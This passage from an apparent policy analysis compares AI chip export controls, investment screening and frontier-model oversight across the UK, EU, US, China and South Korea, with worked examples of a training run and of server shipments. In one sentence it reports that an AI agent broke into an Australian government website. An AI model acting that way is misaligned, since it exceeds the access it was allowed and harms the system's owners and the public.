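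When the UK introduced the link condition, the United States had already dropped the same test because Nvidia had made chips with slower links for China. One of these, the H800, calculates as fast as the H100, but its links total only about 530 gigabytes a second, so the British rule did not cover it.

In May 2025 the UK government amended the entry's technical parameters, which its *NTE 2025/13* (2025) described as an administrative change. On 16 December it moved the chips to entry 3A501.a.16, in the 500 series. By then the control no longer included the link condition, and the government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025) requires only a TPP of 6,000. The table applies both wordings to five chips, using the makers' published speeds.

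| Chip | Approximate TPP | Links of 600 GB/s or more? | Covered in April 2024? | Covered in December 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia H800 | 15,800 | No | No | Yes |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | 6,700 | No | No | Yes |
| Graphcore Bow | 5,600 | No | No | No |
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | Yes | Unclear | No |

Removing the interconnect test extended the controls to the H800, but also to the RTX 5090, a graphics card that Nvidia sells mainly to gamers.

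It is unclear whether the 2024 text controlled the A100, because it defined bit length as that of the longest number going into or coming out of an operation. The A100 multiplies 16-bit numbers but can keep the running total at 32 bits, so a literal reading gives 312 × 32 = 9,984, well over the threshold. The current text counts only the numbers being multiplied, which gives 4,992. Officials probably did not intend the higher figure, but an exporter could not have been sure of that from the text.

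The new entry is also narrower because 3A501.a.16 refers only to digital processing units, whereas the 2024 version included chips that calculate with analogue signals. Several start-ups are trying to build analogue AI chips because such chips could use less electricity. If one succeeds, its chips may not need a licence under this entry, however fast they are.

### Why the British and European lists match

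The British and EU entries share a threshold, a formula and the rule about dense calculations. They also contain the same arithmetical error in the 16-bit example, so they are very unlikely to have been written independently.

This is partly because friendly governments have been agreeing controls outside the international regimes, in which Russia can block proposals. The British list puts a code letter beside each entry that came from a regime, such as W for the Wassenaar Arrangement, and 3A501 has none. The clearest sign of coordination is that France, Spain and Canada adopted the same figures as Britain for quantum computers at around the same time. Britain's quantum entries, introduced alongside the chip control, start at 34 qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, with a set of permitted error rates.

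Wassenaar still handles routine business. Its members agreed 40 changes to their control lists in December 2025, according to the UK government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026). Coordination outside Wassenaar is also limited. Britain and the EU did not adopt the lower American threshold of 4,800.

The other reason is Northern Ireland, where EU export rules on dual-use goods still apply directly under the post-Brexit settlement. The EU's new list took effect there on 15 November 2025, but Great Britain did not change its own list until 16 December. For that month, companies in Northern Ireland needed a licence to export some lithography and deposition machines that companies in Great Britain could export without one.

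The Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2025/30* (2025) says the move to the 500 series was made for alignment between the two parts of the UK. The government's explanatory memorandum, quoted by Baker McKenzie, also says it wanted to avoid regulatory divergence.

Britain could legally set a different threshold for England, Scotland and Wales, but companies would then have to follow two lists within one country. This gives ministers a strong practical reason to follow the EU, though Britain had the 6,000 threshold for chips first. In October, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026) proposed another round of changes. Ministers laid the regulations before Parliament on 3 November. Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026), which reproduces the updated notice, gives the planned start date as 1 December, 11 days after the EU's latest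 list took effect.

### How officials decide, and what the figures leave out

The business secretary grants or refuses each licence for the whole country, with advice from the foreign and defence ministries. Officials judge applications against eight published criteria, including national security and the risk that a buyer will divert the goods, for example by reverse-engineering them. Unlike the American rules, the criteria contain no presumption of denial for fast chips going to China. The annual report says only that approvals for China in 2025 were consistent with the government's review of its China policy. That review noted that China and Hong Kong together were Britain's third-largest trading partner.

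In 2025 the government issued 10,414 standard individual export licences and refused 501. It reports a refusal rate of 3.6 per cent for individual licences, down from 4.6 per cent in 2024, but this calculation includes almost 2,900 applications for goods that turned out not to need a licence. Without them, the 2025 rate is also 4.6 per cent. The government cited diversion, the most common ground for refusal, in 437 cases and national security in 113.

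These totals cover goods ranging from rifles to laboratory chemicals. The annual report does not break them down by control entry, so it does not show how many AI-chip licences were granted or refused. The government also warns that problems extracting data from a new licensing system affected its published statistics from the start of 2023 to March 2025. That period includes the chip control's entire first year, so even a count by control entry might be incomplete.

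An export licence is also weak evidence of a shipment, because most licences last two years and some exporters never use them. Officials are working with the tax authority, HMRC, on a way to publish how much companies ship.

Refusal figures exclude sales that companies abandon before applying. Exporters can ask the licensing unit whether it has concerns about a particular customer. Officials completed 9,827 of these enquiries in 2025 and sent 1,085 letters expressing concern about weapons of mass destruction or military use. The letters advise exporters to apply for a licence, but some exporters presumably drop the sale instead.

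Exporters may still need a licence for chips below 6,000 TPP. Under the military end-use control, officials can require a licence for an unlisted item if it may go to the armed forces, police or security services of a country under a British arms embargo, or to someone acting for them. The government extended this control in 2022, and it applies to China. It contributed to 194 refusals in 2025, compared with 447 in 2023. The figures do not show which goods were refused, but officials could use the control to stop the sale of a slower AI chip to a Chinese military laboratory.

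### General licences for allies

Open general licences, the British equivalent of the EU's general authorisations, let exporters ship listed goods to approved countries after registering. *Notice to Exporters 2025/33* (Berry, 2025) reported that officials updated six of these licences in December 2025 to match the new control numbers.

In June 2026 the UK government merged its two main general licences for dual-use goods. Baker McKenzie's *UK introduces new Open General Export Licence for dual-use items* lists the EU, the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan among the places the old licences already covered. The new licence adds South Korea, Singapore, Chile, Uruguay and the British Overseas Territories, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The UK's new consolidated Dual-Use Open General Export Licence*. Officials expect it to save exporters more than 500 individual applications a year.

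AI chips probably qualify for the new licence. The December 2025 control list marks goods excluded from GEA001, one of the older licences, and the chip entry has no such mark. The National Law Review adds that merging the licences did not loosen the rules on which goods exporters can send, so the new licence should treat chips much as GEA001 did.

If so, Britain made it easier to send AI chips to Singapore five months before the United States named Singapore a high risk for diversion. A British exporter of Nvidia chips would still have to comply with the American rule, which covers re-exports. Without that rule, a dealer could ship the chips to Singapore after registering once, and British officials would not examine each sale beforehand.

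### Enforcement

HMRC enforces the controls with the Border Force. In 2025 they seized controlled goods 172 times, down from 233 the year before, and stopped unlisted goods in another 77 cases because of their likely use. Four companies agreed to pay a total of £4.3 million to settle breaches without prosecution. Inspectors from the licensing unit carried out 383 compliance checks, and about a quarter of the companies they checked for the first time had seriously broken their licence terms.

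Prosecutions are much rarer. Between 2021 and 2025, the courts convicted two companies of breaking strategic export controls, one over military training equipment for Qatar and the other over a chemical for Pakistan. Neither case involved chips. The UK government's *Notices to exporters* page records that a company director went to prison in 2026 for an illegal export.

This record shows that the system has working inspectors and real penalties, but it includes no AI-chip cases, so it offers no basis for judging the new entry. Smugglers may have little reason to go through Britain, or the authorities may not be catching them, and the published totals are consistent with either explanation.

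### Blocking the sale of chip companies and designs

Export controls cannot stop a foreign buyer from acquiring a British chip company and its know-how, but ministers can block such a deal under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which came into force in January 2022. A buyer must notify the government and wait for approval before acquiring more than 25 per cent of a company in certain sensitive fields. There were initially 17 of these fields, including AI, computing hardware and advanced materials, which covers semiconductors. A deal that needs approval and goes ahead without it is legally void.

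Ministers can also review purchases that no one has to report, including purchases of patents, designs and software. After a first review of up to 30 working days, they can open a full investigation, and then impose conditions, block the deal or order the buyer to undo it. These powers apply to buyers of any nationality, including British ones.

The best-known chip case involves Nexperia, the Chinese-owned company at the centre of the later Dutch dispute. Nexperia held about 14 per cent of Newport Wafer Fab in Wales, then Britain's largest chip factory, before taking full control in July 2021. The Act let ministers review deals completed since November 2020, and in November 2022 they ordered Nexperia to sell at least 86 per cent of the factory. They were concerned about advanced chipmaking know-how at the site and in the group of semiconductor companies around it. The American company Vishay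 completed its $177 million purchase of the factory in March 2024.

Newport made fairly simple power chips, many of them for cars, and no AI processors, so an export control with a TPP threshold would not have covered its products. The Act is the broader power because ministers can use it to protect a skill or a location without first defining a technical limit.

Ministers have also intervened in deals involving chip design. In July 2022 they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing image-sensing technology to a Chinese company, and the next month they blocked the sale of Pulsic, which makes chip-design software, to a Hong Kong company. In November 2024 they ordered a Chinese-controlled shareholder to sell its 80.2 per cent stake in FTDI, a chip designer in Glasgow.

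Buyers from friendly countries can face a review too. The Cabinet Office's *Acquisition of patent applications and associated know-how* (2026), published in August, concerns the University of Birmingham's sale of patent applications to Lace Lithography, a Norwegian company. The applications cover making chips with beams of atoms.

Such orders are unusual. In the year to March 2025 the government received 1,143 notifications across all fields and issued 17 final orders, most of which imposed conditions without blocking the deal. Some important sales also happened before the period that ministers can review under the Act. For example, Canyon Bridge, an investment firm with Chinese state backing, bought the graphics-chip designer Imagination Technologies in 2017.

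### How much can Britain withhold?

Britain has little control over the supply of finished AI chips. Chinese buyers do not depend on British resellers, and Nvidia chips exported from Britain must also comply with American law, so either government can block a sale that the other would allow. The US Bureau of Industry and Security also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of its November 2026 rule and may respond with import restrictions or new licence requirements. This gives British ministers a reason to enforce controls on chips that Britain does not make.

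Many sales involving British companies fall outside the chip entry. A broker in London who arranges a shipment from Taiwan to Malaysia would not normally need a British licence, because the UK's trade-control licences mainly cover weapons. As in the EU, renting chips in a local data centre needs no export licence.

Processor designs give Britain more influence. Arm, based in Cambridge and controlled by the Japanese group SoftBank, designs processor cores that other companies build into their chips, including the central processors that Nvidia pairs with its AI chips. In December 2022 the *Financial Times* reported that Arm would not sell its most powerful server designs to Alibaba because it expected the British and American governments to refuse licences. The AI-chip entry did not exist then, and the abandoned sale would not have appeared in any count of licence refusals.

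The UK does not fully control exports even of chips designed in Britain. Graphcore, a Bristol company that SoftBank bought in 2024, designed AI processors and had TSMC make them in Taiwan. Its Bow chip has a TPP of about 5,600, which is below the British threshold but above the American one. When the United States tightened its rules in 2023, Graphcore stopped selling in China and blamed the American controls. The UK did not introduce its chip entry until April 2024, and the Bow would not have needed a licence under it.

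## How would the same training run and the same chip shipment fare under each government?

In the first of two examples, a company trains a chatbot model with 500 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. In the second, a dealer sends 100 servers full of AI chips to a buyer in China, and then to one in Singapore. Neither example is extreme for late 2026, since several laboratories have trained models with more compute and 100 servers is a small order.

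### A training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP

The standard estimate gives 6 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Nvidia's H100 has a peak speed of about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed, 10,000 H100s perform about 4 × 10^18 operations a second and finish the run in about 88 days. The computing equipment draws roughly 12.5 megawatts.

The run passes 10^23 FLOP, the EU's indicative threshold for a general-purpose model, after seven hours, and 10^25, the EU's systemic-risk threshold, after 29 days. It never reaches 10^26, the threshold in the California and New York laws. To reach it, the company would need more than 33 trillion tokens and either 292 days on the same chips or 88 days on about 33,000 chips.

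The table assumes each company is based in the place named, trains and sells the model there, and earns more than $500 million a year. The American company is in California. Each cell lists the authority the company must notify and what that authority can do.

| Company's home | Model released to the public | Model kept inside the company | Run enlarged past 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | None. Federal agencies can test the model if the company agrees | None | California's emergency office receives incident reports and risk summaries, even if the model stays inside the company |
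| EU | The AI Office, during training. It can demand information and access, and later order a withdrawal | Probably none | No change |
| China | Provincial and national internet regulators, before launch. They test the model's answers and can refuse the filing | None | No change |
| UK | None. The AI Security Institute can test the model if the company agrees | None | No change |

If the company releases the model, the EU's AI Office learns of it first. The company must notify the office within two weeks of learning that the run will pass 10^25 FLOP, and a company that has booked 10,000 chips for three months knows this before it starts. Even a company that noticed only when the run passed that threshold would have to notify the office by about day 43, halfway through the run. The AI Office could then ask questions about the model but could not stop the training.

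Chinese regulators would first see the model after day 88, when the company applied to its provincial internet office. If the filing took two months, the average in Beijing, the launch would come around day 150. Of the four governments, only China's routinely requires companies launching a chatbot to first submit a filing that officials can refuse.

The run uses less than a third of the compute that would bring it under California's law. The federal government's voluntary framework could still cover the model because of its cyber capabilities, but the company could decline to take part, just as a British company could decline to work with the AI Security Institute.

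For this run, where the company sells matters more than where it is based. The Californian company has no compute-based duties until it adds European customers, and then it has all the EU's systemic-risk duties.

### If the company keeps the model to itself

If a company trained a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and used it only to write its own software or help design its next model, it would not have to tell the American, British or Chinese government about the model.

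The EU's position is less certain. Recital 97 of the AI Act says the model duties should not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for other people and do not affect anyone's rights. But it also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The duties fall on a "provider", and a company normally becomes one by placing a model on the market, so the AI Office would find it hard to apply them to a model that nobody outside the company can use. A company whose internal model writes much of the code in a product it sells in Europe would have a weaker defence.

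The company could also start training before it decides whether to release the model. It might then argue that it was not yet a provider and notify the AI Office only once it had decided to sell. This would undermine the EU's main advantage, which is that officials can learn of a model during training.

California's law covers internal models above 10^26 FLOP more clearly than the EU's does. A company counts as a frontier developer once it starts training a model that it intends to take past that threshold. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The developer writes the assessment itself, and the law does not require it to announce the run or let the state test the model. Still, neither Chinese nor British law requires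 as much for an internal model.

The largest gap is therefore a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP that never leaves the company. Some governments would still know about the data centre through energy and cyber security rules, but none of these rules requires the operator to say what the chips are computing. With cooling, the 88-day run would use about 32 million kilowatt-hours, more than six times the annual consumption at which a new project in China generally needs an energy review. In the EU, operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report their energy use every year. The UK's cyber security bill would cover the site even if the company ran it only for itself, because its 12.5 megawatts exceed the bill's 10-megawatt threshold.

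### How the chips compare with the thresholds

The second case depends first on each chip's Total Processing Performance (TPP). *BIS Reverses Course*, by Introl, a company that installs data-centre equipment, gives the TPP of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The H100 calculates at the same speed as the H200, so it has the same TPP. The other values are based on the makers' published speeds for dense calculations.

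| Chip | Peak speed, trillion operations a second | TPP | At or above the American 4,800? | At or above the EU and UK 6,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 at 16 bits | 2,368 | No | No |
| Nvidia A100 | 312 at 16 bits | 4,992 | Yes | No |
| Nvidia L40S | 733 at 8 bits | 5,864 | Yes | No |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | 1,000 at 8 bits | 8,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 989.5 at 16 bits | 15,832 | Yes | Yes |
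| AMD MI325X | 1,300 at 16 bits | 20,800 | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 at 8 bits | 36,000 | Yes | Yes |

The A100 and the L40S, a data-centre card from 2023, fall between the American threshold and the European one. Putting several in one server does not bring them under the European controls. Eight A100s have a combined TPP of almost 40,000, but the European Commission's entry adds up only the processing units on a single integrated circuit, and the entry for computers covers only those containing a circuit that reaches 6,000 by itself.

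Two other provisions could cover a slower chip in the EU. The common list has an older entry, 3A001.a.9, for "neural network integrated circuits", with no minimum speed. It probably does not cover general-purpose graphics processors such as the A100, since it refers to the newer entry for fast digital chips, but it is less clear whether it covers a chip built only to run neural networks. Finland's national list also covers graphics processors and Google-style tensor processors, according to Lester, so a shipment from Helsinki might need permission when one from Rotterdam did not.

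American rules extend to less powerful chips. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), introduced performance density, which is total processing performance (TPP) divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. A chip needs a licence for export to China if it has a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2, or a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6. These limits stop manufacturers from avoiding the 4,800 TPP threshold by selling many small, efficient chips in place of one large one.

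Nvidia designed the H20 to fit just below these limits. Its TPP is 2,368, compared with the limit of 2,400, and its area of about 814 square millimetres gives a density of 2.9. BIS responded in April 2025 with a letter requiring Nvidia to get a licence to send the H20 to China, based on the speed of the chip's memory and links. Such a letter binds the company that receives it. A dealer in Frankfurt with a few H20 servers and no letter could therefore probably sell them to an ordinary commercial buyer in Shanghai without a German or American licence. Other American rules on military users and supercomputers would still apply.

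AMD's MI325X is 1 per cent below the TPP limit of 21,000 for case-by-case review of sales to China. Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B200 is far above the limit, so BIS refuses applications to export it there by default.

### A hundred H100 servers for China or Singapore

The example shipment is 100 servers with eight H100s each. The last row of the table uses Huawei servers instead, because China does not make H100s.

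| Sent from | To a Chinese company in Shanghai | To a Singaporean company in Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| United States | American licence, which officials judge case by case | American licence |
| Germany | German licence and an American one, which officials presume they will refuse | German and American licences |
| UK | British licence and an American one, which officials presume they will refuse | Probably a one-time British registration, and an American licence |
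| China (Huawei servers) | No export, so no export licence | No known Chinese licence, but a risk of American penalties |

The servers are more likely to reach Shanghai from Texas than from Frankfurt. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eases review only for exports from the United States and keeps the presumption of denial for re-exports and other shipments from abroad. A German licence does not bind American officials, and it is of no use to the dealer if they refuse a US licence.

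The American exporter must also keep its total shipments of the product to China and Macau to no more than half of what American customers have received. The laboratory that tests the chips must be headquartered in the United States, and the exporter must list any remote users who are in China or seven other places, or whose parent companies are.

The Frankfurt dealer might do better to send the servers to the United States and have an American company export them. This would add cost and delay, and BIS could still refuse the licence. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) describes a 25 per cent American import duty on similar chips, which could apply when the servers enter the United States. A shipment with an American licence would also need Beijing's permission to enter mainland China.

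For shipments to Singapore, the buyer's ownership matters more than where the servers ship from. A shipment to a Singaporean company needs an American licence, but one to an American cloud company's data centre in Singapore does not, provided the exporter reports it. If the buyer is the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company, BIS reviews the licence application with a presumption of denial.

Under these rules, a Chinese company's head office in Shanghai can seek H100s from the United States under case-by-case review, while its subsidiary in Singapore faces a presumption of denial for the same chips. BIS may prefer a declared sale to China, with its tests and supply conditions, to dealing with a data centre in a country where it suspects diversion. The rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, as Morrison Foerster points out, so chips can go there under the easier review.

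If the Singaporean company rented all 800 chips to Chinese customers, it would also need a licence for that use, because their combined TPP of about 12.7 million exceeds the November rule's limit of 12 million. With 94 servers, it would stay just below the limit.

### When American law decides for goods in Europe

American re-export rules apply to a server in Frankfurt even if its H100s came straight from TSMC's factory in Taiwan, because the foreign direct product rule covers advanced chips made abroad with American technology.

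The Biden administration's January 2025 rule extended the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips from certain groups of countries to the whole world. The Trump administration repealed most of that rule in November 2026 but kept this part, which Morrison Foerster calls a major development. American export rules often exempt goods with only a little controlled American content, but this exemption would rarely help a European dealer because AI chips account for most of the value of an AI server.

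American officials need German help to seize servers in Germany, but they can fine a dealer that has business in the United States or cut it off from future American chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security also says it may put companies involved in evasion on the Entity List, which would make suppliers elsewhere reluctant to deal with them.

For several shipments, only the American decision matters. BIS applies a presumption of denial to A100 servers bound for Shanghai, which are below the EU threshold, and to H100 servers bound for a Chinese-owned data centre in Poland, which never leave the EU. If the British general licence covers a London dealer's H100 sale to a Singaporean company, only BIS would review that sale beforehand.

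European law is stricter for some other destinations. The United States would allow the sale of the H100 servers to an Indian company without a licence application, because India is outside the country groups that require a licence and is not one of the five countries that BIS added in November. A dealer in Frankfurt would still need an individual German licence, because the EU's general authorisation does not include India, and the German government could refuse to grant one.

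For sales to China, the EU and UK chip entries give their governments a veto, but not the power to let American-controlled chips through.

### Huawei servers and a shipment of gallium

Huawei's Ascend 950 has a TPP of 8,000, so exporting it from the EU or the UK would require a licence. China appears to have no comparable export threshold for AI chips, so Chinese export law would probably not prevent Huawei from sending 100 Ascend servers to Singapore.

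American export controls could apply even to this sale. In May 2025, BIS warned that Chinese companies had probably developed or produced advanced chips such as Huawei's Ascend 910 series in breach of those controls. Anyone who used or dealt in the chips without permission, in any country, risked penalties. The warning predates the Ascend 950, but the same reasoning would apply to a newer chip that Huawei's suppliers made with American equipment. A Singaporean data centre that also wanted Nvidia chips would have a strong reason to refuse the Huawei servers.

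Chinese officials would scrutinise the export of a tonne of gallium much more closely. The exporter would have to apply to the commerce ministry for a licence, name the final user and describe the intended use, whether the buyer was in Singapore, Germany or the United States. The ministry normally has 45 working days to decide.

China has suspended its December 2024 ban on gallium sales to American buyers, but not for military users. Under the notice that introduced the ban, organisations and individuals in any country can also face legal action if they pass restricted Chinese goods to American recipients in breach of its terms. A trader in Singapore who bought gallium under a Chinese licence and sold it to an American missile manufacturer would break Chinese law, much as the Frankfurt dealer would break American law by sending A100s to Shanghai without permission.

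China's gallium controls are harder to enforce, because the metal has no serial number and a refiner can mix it with gallium from elsewhere. Chinese officials would depend largely on the trader's declarations and on the threat to withhold later shipments.

### A Chinese company trains its model in Frankfurt

A Chinese company could combine the two cases by renting 10,000 H100s from a German data-centre operator, training the 3 × 10^25 FLOP model there and releasing it only in China. The run would be well above the EU's systemic-risk threshold, but the company would not have to notify the AI Office because it would not be offering the model in the EU. No hardware would leave Germany, so no European export licence would be needed. The Chinese internet regulator would first see the model when the company applied to launch its chatbot.

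Of the four governments, only the American one has a legal say over the run while it is under way. The 10,000 chips have a combined TPP of about 158 million, 13 times the limit in the November rule. The German operator therefore needs an American licence to serve this customer, even if it bought the chips years ago for other customers. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule covers later changes in how a data centre uses its chips, whether or not the operator took part in the original export. If the operator kept the customer below the limit, at about 750 chips, the run would take more than three years.

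BIS would judge the application case by case. The Chinese company would therefore have a better chance of renting H100s from a German operator than of buying them for its own data centre in Germany, where a presumption of denial applies.

Before 19 November 2026, the operator would not have needed this licence. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that its rules did not cover supplying computing power over the internet. A Chinese company could then have trained the model in Frankfurt without anyone having to notify any of the four governments until the filing in China.

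The 90-day deadline for operators that already had such customers falls on 17 February 2027. BIS also makes claims about whether some earlier rentals were lawful, and Morrison Foerster thinks those claims could be challenged. The deadline will be an early test of how far European operators comply with an American rule on computing done entirely in Europe.

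## Why do the four governments differ?

The EU imposes legal duties on developers of large models, China checks public AI services before launch, and the UK relies on developers' cooperation. The US federal government places few duties on developers. All four governments require licences for some exports that AI depends on. Possible explanations for the differences are each government's position in the supply chain, its rivalries and alliances, its traditions of regulation, and where the leading developers are based.

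### What each explanation predicts

The idea that governments withhold what they dominate draws on research into economic networks. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, argue that global networks often grow unevenly, so that a few hubs have far more connections than the rest. A government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it and cut an adversary off, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon and chokepoint effects. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, describes the result as a bargaining advantage over others in the network.

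According to Farrell and Newman, a government with a hub on its territory also needs effective jurisdiction over that hub, and domestic institutions and norms that let it act. For AI, the theory predicts that the United States will control chips, the Netherlands and Japan chipmaking machines, South Korea memory, Taiwan manufacturing and China minerals. It predicts that the UK will control very little, and it explains almost nothing about domestic oversight.

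If policy depends mainly on where developers are located, we would expect governments to spare their own leading firms and regulate imported models. The United States and China would then have light rules at home, while the EU, the UK and Japan would have strict ones.

If rivalry and alliance explain the differences, we would expect governments to restrict exports after a new threat or an American request, even if they make few of the goods. We would also expect allies' rules to resemble the American ones and come later. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reflects the thinking behind such policies, arguing that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have a narrow window to pull ahead.

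Rivalry could also discourage rules at home. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed outside safety checks whenever AI reached a certain level of ability. President Trump resisted such limits because the United States might fall behind China, according to 윤 (2026), in *불 붙는 美 'AI 개발 감속론'…韓 'AI기본법' 다시 보니*.

The four governments may differ because each applies its familiar regulatory methods to AI. The EU has long made companies responsible for the safety of products they sell in its market, China has long controlled public information, and the UK is said to prefer voluntary arrangements. This explanation predicts what form a duty will take better than how strict it will be. It also implies that policies will change slowly and that governments will seldom copy rules from abroad.

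### Who has the compute, and who controls its supply?

The United States has most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips that China makes itself. The American share of new compute reached 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese news site Yam News (2026), which reported on the same research. China had about 18 per cent of the chips by number but relied more on slower models.

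Smuggling makes China's share less certain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total compute. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents. If the 10 per cent figure left out all smuggled chips, China's true share would be about 15 per cent, still far below the American share.

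Other measures give similar results. China has three of the world's 60 largest AI data centres (Liang, 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*), although sites of that size contain only about 27 per cent of deployed AI compute. In May 2025, Germany, Japan and France had only marginal shares of the computing power in Epoch AI's data on large clusters. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that Europe will have about 5 per cent of world compute in 2031, China 15 per cent and other countries 11 per cent, which would leave the United States with 69 per cent.

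Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. An American law that required owners of large clusters to report how those clusters are used would therefore apply mainly to a few domestic firms.

Frontier developers are based in much the same places as the chips. American and Chinese companies developed 30 of the 33 models that Epoch AI listed in mid-2025 as trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. None came from a developer headquartered in Japan, South Korea or Taiwan. The list also had no separate British entry, although Google DeepMind is based in London. A chart by the writer Poleg, updated in August 2026, shows that the United States and China still account for nearly all the estimated training compute in Epoch AI's database of notable models.

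Control of the chip supply chain is spread across more countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that Nvidia's chips provide over 60 per cent of global AI compute and that TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. South Korea is the strongest producer of memory chips, according to MLex's *South Korea unveils strategies to strengthen AI chip sectors* (2025). Dutch and Japanese companies had more than 99 per cent of the market for the main lithography machines in 2019, according to figures cited in *International Unilateral Export Controls*, a comparison by the law firm Akin.

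| Stage of supply | Home of the leading suppliers | Governments whose export controls matter most |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip design | United States | United States |
| AI chip manufacturing | Taiwan | United States, with some Taiwanese controls |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | United States |
| Lithography machines | Netherlands and Japan | Netherlands, Japan and the United States |
| Refined rare earths | China | China |

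The United States, rather than the suppliers' own governments, has the most important controls in chip manufacturing and memory. It claims authority over chips that foreign factories make with American technology. In December 2024 it applied the same principle to high-bandwidth memory, according to The Asia Business Daily's report on a meeting between the South Korean government and its chip industry. One country can therefore host a chokepoint while another country's government decides who may buy from it. This is consistent with Farrell and Newman's condition of effective jurisdiction, but not with the simpler claim that governments withhold what they dominate.

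### How well do the explanations fit the original four?

Each country's position in the supply chain explains the American chip controls and China's mineral controls, but it does not explain why the UK and the EU require export licences for AI chips above a Total Processing Performance of 6,000. Neither makes many such chips, so the rule gave them little power over anyone.

The EU fits the explanation based on developers' location fairly well. Its systemic-risk duties fall almost entirely on foreign developers, and France and Germany, home to Europe's few contenders, wanted a higher threshold. Australia seems to be taking a similar course. According to ZDNet Korea (2026), its government announced plans in November 2026 to create a new regulator and require frontier developers to undergo independent evaluation and report incidents. However, OpenAI had told the Australian government in September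 that an AI agent had broken into a government website. That incident could explain the plans even if the government had no wish to burden foreign firms.

On this account, the UK should also have strict rules, because it imports most of its frontier models, but it has imposed no duties on their developers. China should be lenient towards its own companies, but it makes them file public chatbots and pass tests before launch, although it does not regulate their training runs. California is also hard to explain, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all based there, yet the state has stricter rules for large models than the federal government does.

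Alliance or rivalry with the United States can explain why countries with little to withhold adopted outward controls. The Dutch government blocked the sale of an extreme-ultraviolet machine after American officials intervened, and the UK and the EU added chip entries to their export control lists after the United States did. China announced several of its mineral controls soon after new American restrictions.

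Russia's vetoes in the international export-control regimes also help explain the timing. The United States, the UK and other partners responded by coordinating outside those regimes, in what a 2025 legal briefing on Mondaq calls "Wassenaar Minus One". The UK and the other partners might have wanted common controls on quantum computers or fast chips even without pressure from Washington. But the vetoes cannot explain the Dutch decision on extreme-ultraviolet machines, which came in 2019 and used an existing control.

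Rivalry over AI is consistent with the American preference for voluntary testing at home. It may also have influenced Britain, where ministers reportedly did not want to diverge from the Trump administration. But the EU passed a binding law even though it also depends on the United States for its defence. China is competing too, yet its filing procedure can delay a product by two months.

Regulatory tradition explains what triggers a legal duty better than it explains the other differences. The AI Act applies when a company places a model on the European market, much as product law does, and China's rules apply when a service can influence public opinion. Tradition explains the UK's approach less well than it seems to, because Parliament has given regulators strong legal powers over medicines, banks and online platforms, and Labour promised binding rules for AI in 2024. If ministers had kept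 that promise, commentators could have called those rules typical of the UK too.

Tradition also cannot explain quick reversals. President Trump rescinded President Biden's reporting order for large training runs after 15 months, and American regulatory culture had hardly changed in that time. Nor does it explain why the EU and the UK adopted the same threshold for chips despite having such different rules for models.

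### South Korea has a compute threshold but has not used its power over memory

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 requires operators of certain systems to identify, assess and reduce risks, set up a way to monitor and respond to incidents, and send the results to the science minister. ZDNet Korea reports that, under the decree implementing the Act, a system is covered by Article 32 only if it took at least 10^26 FLOP to train, uses the most advanced AI technology, and threatens widespread and serious effects on people's lives, physical safety or basic rights.

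A draft notice from the ministry would require operators to submit results within three months of confirming that the duty applies, within a month of a material change or new risk, and within seven days of a serious incident, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*. They would also have to report every year.

The duties are broad, but for now they probably apply to very few systems. Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, reported that when the law took effect, the government believed no model in South Korea or abroad met the conditions. If Epoch AI's estimates are right, Grok-3 used more than four times the threshold amount of compute, so compute alone cannot be the reason. Some model is always the most advanced, so officials presumably either judged that none of the largest models posed a serious enough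 risk or did not accept the outside estimates.

Penalties are also light. A company faces a fine only if it ignores an order to correct a violation, and the maximum is 30 million won (about $20,300), roughly a thousandth of the EU's €15 million. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, says that investigations and fines are generally on hold for at least a year, except in cases of serious social harm such as deaths.

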